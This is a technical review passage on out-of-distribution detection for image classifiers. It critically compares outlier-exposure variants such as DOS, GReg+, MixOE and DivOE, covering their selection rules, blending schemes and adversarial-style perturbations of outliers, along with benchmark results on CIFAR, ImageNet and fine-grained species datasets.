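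DOS did worse on Places365, accepting 59.6% of the scenes as familiar, compared with 54.7% for plain outlier exposure, which uses random outliers and the uniform penalty. Random outliers with DOS's own loss gave 54.9%, so the selection rule is responsible, not the loss. AUROC on Places365 was nearly the same for DOS (88.6%) and the random run (88.7%), which suggests that DOS does worse mainly near the threshold. With ImageNet-RC as the pool, however, DOS did better, accepting 12.7% of Places365 scenes compared with 23.9% for random outliers.

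On ImageNet-10, DOS only slightly outperforms plain outlier exposure, with an FPR95 of 20.7% against 23.8% and an AUROC of 96.76% against 96.72%. Outlier exposure did slightly better on both measures for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The uniform penalty seems to suit this task better than the absent-category loss, since with random outliers its FPR95 was 4.7 points lower. The obvious next test is to combine DOS's selection with the uniform penalty, but the only alternative loss Jiang and colleagues tested was the energy loss.

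With the energy loss, on CIFAR-100 and TI-300K, random outliers gave an FPR95 of 37.7% and DOS gave 29.4%, so DOS still helps, but by 8 points instead of 15. POEM, the posterior-sampling method, gave 55.7%. NTOM's selection gave 84.7%, with an AUROC of 52.4%, which is hardly better than guessing. A result that bad seems more likely to come from failed training than from a somewhat lopsided set of outliers, so it is weak evidence about diversity.

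DOS also needs less of the pool. With a random quarter of the ImageNet outliers its FPR95 was 22.0%, compared with 20.7% for all of them, while NTOM's went from 66.2% to 52.6%. (The same table's figures for random selection are hard to trust, because three of the four repeat values from other methods' rows.)

The black border on the cropped LSUN scenes may explain why POEM's released CIFAR-100 model accepted 49.9% of them, and it is a more likely cause than the selection rule. Jiang and colleagues clipped off the border, and the POEM model they trained with ImageNet-RC accepted 0.1%. That model's average FPR95 over the six collections was 6.9%, against 15.1% in the original paper. A drop from 49.9% to 0.1% on one collection would account for almost all of that difference.

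### The choice of clustering algorithm and its cost

Jiang and colleagues tried other ways of forming the clusters on ImageNet-10:

| Clustering | FPR95 | AUROC | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 20.7% | 96.8% | 4.5 s |
| Spherical K-means | 24.1% | 96.5% | 3.1 s |
| Agglomerative | 38.4% | 95.2% | 0.05 s |
| K-means++ seeding | 48.2% | 95.1% | 2.0 s |

Spherical K-means also rescales the cluster centres to length 1. Agglomerative clustering starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. K-means++ seeding picks well-separated starting points for K-means. Jiang and colleagues also timed two versions of a probabilistic model of directions, but both took about 242 seconds per batch, which was too slow for training.

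These results fit the case for diversity less well than the main ones do. Random outliers gave 28.5% on the same task, so two of the four clustering methods did worse than no clustering. Even the small change from K-means to spherical K-means made the result 3.4 points worse. Spreading the selection evidently isn't enough by itself, and the paper doesn't explain why the K-means groups work so much better.

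Clustering adds modestly to training time on small images. With CIFAR-100 and TI-300K, it takes 0.046 seconds of each 0.384-second training step, or 12%. DOS also has to run the classifier on every candidate, as greedy selection does but random selection does not. The 12% figure can't be assumed for ImageNet-10, where clustering one batch takes about a hundred times as long. Jiang and colleagues argue that DOS makes up for the extra time by converging faster. On CIFAR-100 it performed well early in training, while the random and greedy runs were still improving at epoch 100. The main comparison may therefore have measured those two methods before they finished learning, though they were still far behind DOS at epoch 100.

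### The likeness to coreset selection

A coreset is a small subset of a training set that can be used in place of the whole. Methods that build one from distances between features discard points that lie close to others, assuming that the network learns much the same thing from nearby points. DOS relies on the same assumption, but Jiang and colleagues point out that coreset methods choose from the known data to improve ordinary generalisation, while DOS chooses outliers to improve detection.

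In a common version, the $k$-centre problem, we choose a set $S$ of $k$ points so that every point in the data is close to at least one of them.

$$\min_{|S|=k}\;\max_{x}\;\min_{s\in S} d(x,s)$$

The usual greedy solution keeps adding the point furthest from those already in the set. *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (2024) argues that this tends to pick extreme points, which makes the selection more diverse but less relevant. K-means is less prone to this because its centres are averages that one odd image hardly moves, and because a dense region can get several clusters. K-means++ seeding works more like the $k$-centre rule, since it favours points far from those already chosen. That may be why it did so badly in the ImageNet-10 comparison.

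Selection can also apply informativeness first and diversity second. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does this for a different problem, copying a network with the help of public data. It keeps the points closest to the decision boundary and then applies $k$-centre selection to those. A region with no points near the boundary contributes nothing, which avoids selecting easy examples. DOS selects from every region, which is safer if an easy region may later contain novelties that the classifier gets wrong.

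### Later methods that use clusters

GReg+, introduced by Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024) in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is the closest successor to DOS. It keeps the normalised features, K-means and one cluster per ID image, but takes two outliers from each cluster. The energy margin loss trains the network to reject the lowest-energy outlier, which looks most familiar. The highest-energy outlier is already easy to reject, so GReg+ uses it for a second penalty, on the gradient of the energy with respect to the pixels. This penalty applies only to images already on the right side of their margin.

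This gradient penalty is meant to make a correct decision hold for similar images too. Suppose an outlier's energy is beyond the threshold by a gap $g$, and the energy changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance nearby. Every image within a distance of $g/L$ then gets the same decision, as long as the bound holds that far out. With a gap of 4, halving $L$ from 2 to 1 doubles this radius from 2 to 4. Sharifi and colleagues penalise the gradient at the sampled images and don't compute $L$ for the region around them, so the argument supports using the penalty but doesn't guarantee its result.

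They reran DOS with its published code, using TI-300K as the pool. The figures below are average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 for three network designs:

| Network | DOS | GReg+ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 54.6% | 50.8% |
| WideResNet-40 | 45.3% | 48.1% |
| DenseNet-101 | 34.9% | 30.6% |

GReg+ is ahead of DOS by 1.8 points on average, and their AUROC differs by less than half a point on every network. On DenseNet, nearly 90% of GReg+'s lead comes from resized LSUN and iSUN. On WideResNet, DOS is better on the other four datasets.

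Sharifi and colleagues' DenseNet result for DOS is also 10 points worse than the 24.4% that Jiang and colleagues reported for the same pool and type of network. Again, nearly all of the difference comes from those two collections. DOS accepted 8.2% of resized LSUN and 10.3% of iSUN in the original experiments, but 38.4% and 38.9% in the rerun, about what Jiang and colleagues got with random outliers. On the other four collections, the two papers' averages are close, at 31.9% and 33.1%. DOS's large advantage on resized LSUN and iSUN is therefore in doubt. The rest of its advantage looks solid, and in the rerun DOS was still far ahead of plain outlier exposure, at 60.5%, and the energy loss with random outliers, at 64.4%.

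The gradient penalty contributes little to GReg+'s lead on DenseNet. Without the penalty, GReg+ had an FPR95 of 31.8%, only 1.2 points higher. That version is almost the same as DOS with the energy loss, because an easy outlier beyond the margin adds nothing to that loss. Jiang and colleagues had already reported 29.4% for DOS with the energy loss.

GReg+ has a clearer advantage on 10 ImageNet classes, where its FPR95 was 35.1% against 49.3% for DOS. AUROC was again almost equal, at 92.1% and 92.0%. DOS also had a higher FPR95 than random outliers with the energy loss, which gave 45.2%. These FPR95 values are all much higher than the 20.7% in the DOS paper, but the tasks differ because Sharifi and colleagues picked their 10 classes at random and fine-tuned a pretrained network.

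The two papers also disagree about accuracy on known classes. With a ResNet on CIFAR-100, Sharifi and colleagues measured 47.7% for DOS and 72.4% for GReg+, whereas the DOS paper reports 75.5% for DOS with a DenseNet. The gap between the two DOS figures may come from the different networks or from how accuracy was calculated, since a classifier with a reject class scores lower if every known image it rejects counts as an error. If the 47.7% figure is right, DOS would be too inaccurate to use in that setting, however low its FPR95.

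Clustering does not help on every task. For CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, GReg+ had an FPR95 of 59.0% with 16 clusters, 46.4% with 32 and 30.6% with 64. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 9.9%, 12.1% and 11.3%, all worse than the 7.9% without clustering. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so easy that the network learns what it needs from the pool anyway. Each cluster contributes two outliers, so more clusters also mean more outliers, which may explain part of the CIFAR-100 trend.

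Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used grouping for other purposes or left the selection method unchanged. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* sorts images into three groups by a single score, the total probability that the classifier gives to the rare classes, so two very different images can fall in the same group. *C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses clustering to deal with contamination. Its pool consists of unlabelled images from the place where the system runs, and the method gives less weight in training to those that belong to known classes.

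Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, change the target for each outlier instead. They argue that pushing every prediction towards uniform throws away useful information, such as a school bus being more like a truck than a cat. Their target is a softened version of the classifier's own prediction, and the amount of softening is learned during training. On CIFAR-100, this lowered FPR95 by 9.1 points compared with outlier exposure for far novelties, but by only 0.6 points for near ones.

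In November 2026, Shen and colleagues reported a larger gain with a method that does not change how outliers are chosen. It learns two small sets of directions in feature space, one that reconstructs known images well and one that reconstructs outliers well, and scores an input by the difference between its two reconstruction errors. With Tiny-ImageNet as the outlier pool for CIFAR-10, the method's FPR95 was 4.4%, against 13.8% for plain outlier exposure, 12.7% for GReg and 17.8% for POEM. They did not test DOS, so how DOS would rank against the newest methods is unknown.

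## The case for mixing outliers with known data

Spreading the selection across a pool, as DOS does, can't help if the pool contains nothing close to the known classes. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) argue in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* that classifiers with narrow classes often face this problem. A classifier that tells 200 bird species apart is quite likely to be shown a 201st, and a general collection of photographs may contain nothing that similar, however large and varied it is. Their method, MixOE, tries to supply closer examples by blending known images with outliers.

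### Four tests with narrow classes

When classes are broad, it can be unclear what counts as a novelty. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a leopard shown to a classifier with a cat class. Perhaps the classifier should reject the leopard, or perhaps it should recognise it as a kind of cat. When each class is a single species, a new species is clearly a novelty.

They built four tests from public image collections. In each one, the classifier learns some of the classes, and the held-out classes serve as near novelties:

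| Collection | Known classes | Held-out classes | Near-novelty images (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90 | 10 | 330 |
| Cars | 150 | 46 | 1,860 |
| Butterflies | 150 | 50 | 3,720 |
| Birds | 200 | 55 | 2,220 |

The paper's overview gives 12 held-out aircraft classes, but its appendix lists 10. Zhang and colleagues divided each collection at random three times and averaged the results. The far novelties for each test are images from the other three collections, such as images of cars for the bird classifier.

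The outlier pool comes from WebVision, a set of images collected from Google and Flickr by searching for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, which left 1.95 million. They trained a network on the known classes for 90 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 10 more with each outlier method.

Removing those images keeps the test novelties out of training, but it also leaves a gap around the known classes, because the varied pool that remains has almost no birds in it. Someone building a bird classifier could collect photographs of other birds, so the pool tested may be much worse than the best one they could obtain. Birds were also not entirely new to the network, because it started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes bird classes.

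### How MixOE makes and labels a blend

For each known image $x_{\text{in}}$, MixOE draws an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$ from the pool and a weight $\lambda$ from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. The linear version then overlays the two images, as mixup does:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}}$$

The other version uses the cut-and-paste operation from *CutMix* (2019). It replaces a rectangle in one image with the same region of the other, so that the known image fills a fraction $\lambda$ of the result.

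Both versions mix the label in the same proportion. If $y_{\text{in}}$ is the known image's label vector, as in mixup, and $u$ is the uniform distribution over the $K$ known classes, the target is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)u$$

The target confidence is therefore $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/K$. With $K = 100$ classes and $\lambda = 0.3$, it is 0.307, and each of the other 99 classes gets 0.007. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the target confidence is 0.901, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is 0.01. The classifier's confidence should thus fall steadily as the outlier makes up more of the image.

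MixOE trains on these targets with the cross-entropy loss. Because this loss is linear in the target, it splits into two familiar parts:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde{y}_k\log p_k(\tilde{x}) = \lambda\big[-\log p_y(\tilde{x})\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{unif}}(\tilde{x})$$

The first part is the ordinary classification loss and the second is the uniform penalty from outlier exposure, both applied to the same blended image. If $\lambda$ is always 0, the blend is the outlier itself and only the second part remains, so MixOE reduces to outlier exposure. If $\lambda$ is always 1, MixOE becomes ordinary training on known images.

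The gradient with respect to the $k$th logit is $p_k(\tilde{x}) - \tilde{y}_k$, so MixOE can raise confidence as well as lower it. For example, with 100 classes, a blend with $\lambda = 0.7$ has a target of 0.703 for the right class. If the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.4, training raises it. Outlier exposure would push every class probability on an outlier towards 0.01.

MixOE changes both the diversity and the informativeness of the training outliers, which selection methods trade against each other. Varying $\lambda$ spreads the outliers over a wider range, and high values of $\lambda$ produce images that the classifier probably scores much like known data. An improvement over outlier exposure therefore can't be attributed to either property alone.

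### Near novelties, far novelties and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues report TNR95, which is 100% minus FPR95, so higher is better. In the next two tables, the first row gives the TNR95 of the softmax baseline (MSP), and the other rows give changes from it in percentage points. "Hardest outliers" is outlier exposure with the mining rule from ATOM. The last two rows come from an ablation that blends known images with each other without using any outliers.

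For near novelties:

| Training | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 21.4% | 56.1% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| Outlier exposure | −1.3 | −3.6 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Hardest outliers | −3.1 | −4.9 | −1.0 | −2.3 |
| MixOE, linear | +6.1 | +6.9 | +5.7 | +4.3 |
| MixOE, cut | +8.0 | +12.8 | +7.4 | +4.3 |
| Known images only, linear | +3.5 | +3.0 | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| Known images only, cut | +3.5 | +9.1 | +2.4 | +2.3 |

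For far novelties:

| Training | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 71.2% | 87.4% | 88.5% | 68.7% |
| Outlier exposure | +27.6 | +12.5 | +4.9 | +29.3 |
| Hardest outliers | +27.8 | +12.5 | +3.7 | +29.7 |
| MixOE, linear | +20.0 | +12.2 | +6.4 | +17.6 |
| MixOE, cut | +28.0 | +12.5 | +5.4 | +23.2 |
| Known images only, linear | +8.1 | −2.0 | −0.4 | +2.3 |
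| Known images only, cut | −4.1 | −12.2 | −2.9 | −4.4 |

(For butterflies, the paper's main table repeats the car results in the row for the hardest outliers. The figures above come from its appendix.)

Outlier exposure works very well on far novelties and slightly harms detection of near ones. Choosing the hardest outliers doesn't fix this, and on three of the four collections it does worse than choosing at random. Ranking by difficulty can't find suitable outliers in a pool without birds, because even the hardest images there aren't birds.

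MixOE improved the average result for near novelties on every collection. The cut version beat the baseline in all 12 splits, and the linear version beat it in 11. The exception was an aircraft split, where a difference of two points means little because there are only about 330 near novelties.

The cut version raises AUROC for near novelties by 2.0 to 2.6 points, but the classifier still misses most near novelties on three of the four collections. For birds, FPR95 falls from 77.6% to 73.3%, so the classifier still accepts nearly three in four images of new species as familiar.

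On birds, MixOE also detects far novelties less well than outlier exposure does. Outlier exposure accepts 2% of them as familiar, compared with 8% for the cut version of MixOE and 14% for the linear version. One possible reason is that MixOE rarely trains on an almost pure outlier. Both versions used $\alpha = 1$ for birds, so only one blend in ten has $\lambda$ below 0.1. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the cut version matched outlier exposure on aircraft with $\alpha = 2$, where fewer than 3% of blends are that pure.

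Ordinary accuracy rises too:

| Training | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| MixOE, linear | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| MixOE, cut | +0.5 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +1.4 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that blends close to the known classes act as extra training examples, which is plausible because these collections often have only tens of images per class.

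### How much of the gain needs outliers

Blending known images with each other, without auxiliary outliers, gives about half of MixOE's benefit for near novelties. Averaged over the four collections, the linear version gains 2.7 points without outliers and 5.8 with them, and the cut version gains 4.3 and 8.1. On cars, the cut version gets 71% of its improvement without outliers.

This weakens the explanation that MixOE works by carrying the pool's variety into the region near the known classes. Part of the benefit may come from smoother predictions between classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that blends of known images also spread into the wider region around the classes, so the ablation is consistent with both their coverage argument and the smoothing explanation.

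Outliers matter much more for far novelties. When two known classes are blended, one always has a weight of at least 0.5, so the target confidence never falls below 50%. With 100 classes, outlier exposure trains the classifier towards a much lower confidence of 1%. In the cut version, blends of known images made detection of far novelties worse on all four collections.

*CutMix* reports the opposite of that last result for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Cut-and-paste training improved detection across seven sets of novelties, mostly shrunken or cropped photographs and noise, while mixup made the classifier more overconfident on them than ordinary training did. The effect of blending known images evidently depends on the task.

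Later work has found other limits to mixing. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that blending dissimilar known images can blur the boundary between known and unfamiliar inputs. To avoid this, it adjusts the Beta distribution that sets the blending ratio for each class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) treats half-and-half blends of two known classes as outliers. These blends do not cover enough of the input space, so it adds artificial feature vectors from the sparse edges of a Gaussian fitted to the training data.

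### Why adding mixup to outlier exposure fails

Even if blending known images helps with near novelties and outlier exposure helps with far ones, using both losses together can hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by as much as 10%, and that TNR95 could be 10 points below the softmax baseline for far novelties and 20 points below it for near ones.

They attribute the failure to conflicting targets. Suppose a half-and-half blend of a sparrow and a finch has nearly the same features as some outlier in the pool. Mixup's target for the blend is 50% sparrow and 50% finch. Outlier exposure's target for the outlier is 1% for each of 100 classes. The network can't give very different predictions for nearly identical features, so its predictions fall between the two targets. If the features were identical and the two losses had equal weight, the best prediction would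 be the average of the targets, with 25.5% for each of the two birds, which matches neither target.

MixOE avoids this conflict because it never trains on blends of two known classes. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a two-dimensional feature plot where the two groups overlap, and the paper gives only the worst results for the combined loss.

*DROID* (2025), a method for recognising requests that a text-based assistant does not support, resolves the conflict differently. It blends the features of two known kinds of request and takes real outliers from a collection of reading-comprehension questions, but it labels both the blends and the real outliers as out of scope. About 500 of each per epoch gave the most stable results.

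### Whether blends resemble real near novelties

MixOE assumes that a bird photograph overlaid with an unrelated image can stand in for an unfamiliar bird. To support this, Zhang and colleagues trained an extra layer, on known images only, to reduce the network's 2,048 features to two. They then plotted the known images, the auxiliary outliers, the blends, and the near and far novelties. The auxiliary outliers surrounded the far novelties. The near novelties covered a much wider area, often inside the clusters of known classes. The blends reached much of that area, but the unmixed outliers did not.

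The plot is weak evidence. It comes with no numerical measure of coverage, and the extra layer keeps only what helps separate the known classes, so two images can land on the same spot even if their full features differ greatly.

A photo of a new sparrow species shows an ordinary bird with slightly different markings, while a sparrow photo blended with a guitar photo looks like a double exposure or has a rectangle missing. A network could learn to detect double exposures and sharp edges without learning anything about markings. The better results on held-out species suggest that it learns more than this, but blends of known images also contribute to those results.

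MixOE's soft targets create a further difficulty because they train the classifier to be more confident the closer a novelty lies to the known classes. If a bird classifier with 200 classes gives a new species the same features as blends with $\lambda = 0.9$, MixOE trains the classifier to have a confidence of 0.9005 at that point, and the system will reject the species only if its threshold is higher. MixOE can therefore cover a region without teaching the classifier to reject novelties there.

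Cut-and-paste blends have their own problem, because the target depends on area and not on content. If the known image fills 30% of the blend, the target is the same whether that part contains the whole bird or only sky. *EAT* (2023), a method for datasets in which some classes are rare, pastes images from rare classes onto other images, including outliers. It labels the result as the rare class so that the classifier learns to ignore the background, whereas MixOE would train the classifier to be less confident on a similar image.

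A direct test would be to train on real photographs of some held-out species and compare the result with MixOE on the remaining ones, but Zhang and colleagues did not run it. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), plain outlier exposure clearly beats MixOE on near novelties for CIFAR classifiers, using a pool of everyday objects fairly similar to those novelties. This suggests that real outliers may well be better than blends when suitable ones exist. *BootOOD* (2025) doubts that real outliers can be relied on for narrow classes, even in a carefully chosen pool, and builds artificial ones from the features of known images alone.

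### Later ways of blending

*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) assigns the outlier's share of the label to a reject class. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the target is 30% for the known class and 70% for "none of the above", whatever the number of classes. OpenMix is mainly meant to detect known images that the classifier has misclassified, which outlier exposure makes harder. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure raised the share of wrong predictions that passed the threshold from 30.2% to 38.8%. Training a reject class on unblended outliers helped little, which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues attribute to the distance between those outliers and the misclassified images.

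Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blend the classifier's outputs instead of its inputs. They run the known image and the outlier through the network separately, mix the two sets of logits, and train the result towards MixOE's target. A second loss makes the mixed logits agree with the logits for the blended image:

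$$\big\lVert \lambda f(x_{\text{in}}) + (1-\lambda) f(x_{\text{out}}) - f(\tilde{x}) \big\rVert_2$$

On birds with $\alpha = 1$, FPR95 was 3.5% for MixOE, 12.8% for mixed logits alone and 0.8% for mixed logits with the second loss. This pattern fits the coverage argument, because with mixed logits alone the network processes only the two original images, and the second loss adds the blended image to training. Adding the second loss to ordinary MixOE reduced FPR95 to 0.4%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 79.6%.

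However, these results are doubtful evidence about near novelties. Shinohara and colleagues describe their test images as held-out classes, as in the original experiments, but MixOE's FPR95 on new birds in those experiments was about 73%. A figure of 3.5% is more typical of far novelties.

Wan and colleagues combined MixOE with AOE's softened targets. For near novelties, FPR95 fell by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 3.1 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 improvement was smaller than the variation between runs.

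Image generators may offer a way to create outliers without overlaying two images. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from a known image and uses a multimodal language model to name what it contains besides the main object. A diffusion model then repaints part of the image, and the method adjusts the result over several steps, using an ordinary classifier's energy score to move it towards the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images. Like MixOE, this creates outliers close to the known classes, but it requires three large models instead of just a weighted average.

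## The case for extrapolating outliers with gradient steps

Diversified Outlier Exposure (DivOE), which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the classifier to decide how to change each outlier, while MixOE moves an outlier towards a known image without checking how the classifier responds. Zhu and colleagues doubt that a realistic pool of outliers can cover the boundary around the known classes, so they push the outliers they have towards that boundary. They call this extrapolation because the new images can lie outside the range of the originals, whereas a blend always lies between two existing images.

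### How DivOE alters a batch

In the standard settings, each training step uses 128 known images and 128 outliers:

1. Choose a fraction $r = 0.5$ of the outliers and leave the others unchanged.
2. For each chosen outlier, compute the gradient of the outlier penalty with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the penalty.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\varepsilon = 0.05$ from its original value, bring it back to that limit.
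5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has moved five times.
6. Train on the known images and both groups of outliers, using the uniform penalty from outlier exposure.

On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 is about 13 of the usual 256 brightness levels. Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell_{\text{unif}}(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

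where $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ is the projection in step 4.

An invented example has an outlier with two pixels, (0.50, 0.40), and a classifier with two classes, cat and lorry. The cat logit is ten times the first pixel and the lorry logit is ten times the second. The logits are therefore 5 and 4, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 73%. The uniform penalty is 0.81, and its minimum with two classes is 0.69. The penalty's gradient with respect to the pixels is about (2.3, −2.3), so the penalty rises if the first pixel brightens and the second darkens. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the first step gives (0.52, 0.38), which raises the probability of "cat" to 80% and the penalty to 0.92.

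The second step gives (0.54, 0.36). The third would give (0.56, 0.34), but both pixels would then be 0.06 from their original values, so the projection returns the image to (0.55, 0.35), where it stays. The classifier is now 88% confident that the outlier is a cat, and training pushes that prediction back towards 50%.

DivOE uses only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel moves by the full $\alpha$ even on easy outliers, where the classifier's prediction is almost uniform and the gradient is tiny. DivOE can therefore turn an outlier that the classifier already rejects into one that it gets wrong, while a selection method can only skip it.

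### An attack with a different purpose

The procedure comes from adversarial training, where developers alter a known image until the classifier mislabels it, then train the classifier to label the altered image correctly. The aim is to resist deliberate tampering, so $\varepsilon$ is usually small enough that a person wouldn't notice the change. In DivOE, $\varepsilon$ limits how far the outliers can be moved, and visible changes are acceptable because there is no attacker to defend against.

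ATOM had already used adversarial perturbations on outliers, but Chen and colleagues did so to build a detector that would withstand attacks. DivOE mainly adds the claim that such perturbations also help with novelties that nobody has tampered with.

Zhu and colleagues argue that an altered image remains an outlier because it starts as a picture of something unfamiliar, and small pixel changes are unlikely to turn it into a picture of a known class. They judge that their examples keep their original content even at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the largest value shown. DivOE can therefore use the ordinary uniform target, whereas MixOE needs softer labels because its blends contain part of a known image.

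This defence also exposes a weakness. If an altered photograph of a guitar still shows a guitar, it isn't a photograph of an unfamiliar bird, even if a bird classifier is now confident that it shows a sparrow. Its features may be close to those of the known classes even though its content is not. Training on it corrects a mistake about altered photographs of guitars, but only experiments can show whether this also helps the classifier detect real novelties. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation may fail when the original outliers are too far from the known data, or when the perturbation can't change them enough.

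### Choosing epsilon and the score to attack

Increasing $\varepsilon$ makes the outliers harder only up to a point. On average, the perturbation raised the outlier loss by 10.8 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 18.8 at 0.05, but only 19.0 at 0.15. Beyond 0.05, the images keep moving away from the originals without becoming much more informative. Zhu and colleagues recommend values from 0.05 to 0.1. They suggest starting with plain outlier exposure and increasing the perturbation strength until results on validation data stop improving.

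On CIFAR-100, with half the outliers altered, FPR95 was 29.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 24.8% at 0.05 and 24.9% at 0.125. Plain outlier exposure gave 27.7%, so the perturbation of 0.01 made detection worse. An even weaker perturbation of 0.005 gave 25.6%, however, so FPR95 did not fall steadily as $\varepsilon$ increased. The cropped LSUN scenes account for the difference, since the classifier accepted 9.4% of them at 0.005 and 30.1% at 0.01.

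Zhu and colleagues also tried two strengths in the same batch, which should make the outliers more varied. Altering a quarter of the outliers with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and another quarter with 0.125 gave an FPR95 of 24.4%, compared with 24.3% in a comparable run that used 0.05 for half the batch.

The gradient steps can raise any familiarity score. Attacking the uniform penalty tends to concentrate probability on one class, while attacking the energy score increases the logits overall. Both improved on plain outlier exposure, and Zhu and colleagues favour MSP as the target. Two other adversarial attacks, C&W and TRADES, gave 24.2% and 24.9% on CIFAR-100, so the exact attack seems to matter little.

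### What the Gaussian theorem shows

The theoretical argument for DivOE adapts POEM's theorem about two Gaussians, where the learner's error rate is the upper tail of the normal distribution:

$$Q(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_z^{\infty} e^{-t^2/2}\,dt$$

Zhu and colleagues write this function as "erf" without defining it. They adapt a theorem from Ming and colleagues, who define the symbol as the upper tail. The standard error function, also written "erf", increases with $z$ and would reverse Zhu and colleagues' conclusion.

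Zhu and colleagues replace one term in POEM's bound, the limit on the outliers' average absolute log-odds, with $a - \tau(\varepsilon)$, where $a$ is a constant below 1 and $\tau(\varepsilon)$ is how much closer extrapolation brings the outliers to the boundary. A larger $\tau(\varepsilon)$ therefore gives a better guarantee.

The theorem assumes that the altered outliers lie nearer the boundary. It doesn't prove that gradient steps put them there, and Zhu and colleagues rely on plots of features and energy scores to show this. They describe $\tau(\varepsilon)$ as added diversity, but it enters the proof only as closeness to the boundary, and the bound doesn't improve when the outliers are more widely spread. The result therefore supports informativeness more directly than diversity. It would also support altering every outlier, which did worse in the experiments than altering none. The objections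 to the original argument apply here too.

### Results against outlier exposure

Zhu and colleagues started with trained classifiers and fine-tuned them, for ten epochs in the CIFAR experiments. The pool was Tiny-ImageNet for CIFAR and the much larger ImageNet-21K for ImageNet. Average FPR95 was as follows:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 13.76% | 27.67% | 61.94% |
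| MixOE | 13.57% | 35.26% | 70.12% |
| NTOM | 17.76% | 27.58% | 66.32% |
| POEM | 17.81% | 26.50% | 67.81% |
| DivOE | 11.66% | 24.80% | 60.12% |

DivOE improves on outlier exposure by 2 to 3 points, which is more than the variation between runs. AUROC rises by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on ImageNet, and classification accuracy changes by less than 0.2 points.

The comparison with NTOM and POEM is less direct, because those runs used the energy loss. With that loss, DivOE had an FPR95 of 16.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.7% on CIFAR-100. It still beat both selection methods, but its lead on CIFAR-10 shrank from about 6 points to less than 2.

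The averages conceal an uneven pattern. These figures come from a separate set of runs with the standard settings:

| Test novelties | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, DivOE | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 21.9% | 11.9% | 54.3% | 33.6% |
| Places365 scenes | 45.2% | 43.3% | 77.2% | 75.1% |
| Cropped LSUN scenes | 1.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Resized LSUN scenes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
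| iSUN scenes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Most of the gain comes from Textures, and DivOE does worse on cropped LSUN. The fabrics in Textures and the landscapes in Places365 are far from the known classes, which are animals and vehicles, yet Zhu and colleagues take the improvements on these datasets as evidence that extrapolated outliers represent novelties close to the known classes. The perturbations add fine patterns to the images, which could also explain why the gain is largest on Textures.

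Plain outlier exposure already rejects nearly all of iSUN and resized LSUN, leaving almost no room for improvement on either. Both collections contain shrunken photographs, as does Tiny-ImageNet, so they may be easy because the classifier has learned to recognise traces of resizing. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that detectors trained on a separate outlier dataset, including those that synthesise further outliers from it, tend to overfit differences between datasets that are unrelated to image content.

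Zhu and colleagues also replaced the gradient steps with other perturbations. On CIFAR-100, random noise reduced FPR95 to 26.2%, which is about half of DivOE's improvement. Gradient steps in the opposite direction, which make outliers easier to reject, gave 27.4%, almost the same as outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, random noise achieved about a quarter of DivOE's improvement. Making outliers harder therefore helps, but much of the benefit on CIFAR-100 doesn't depend on it.

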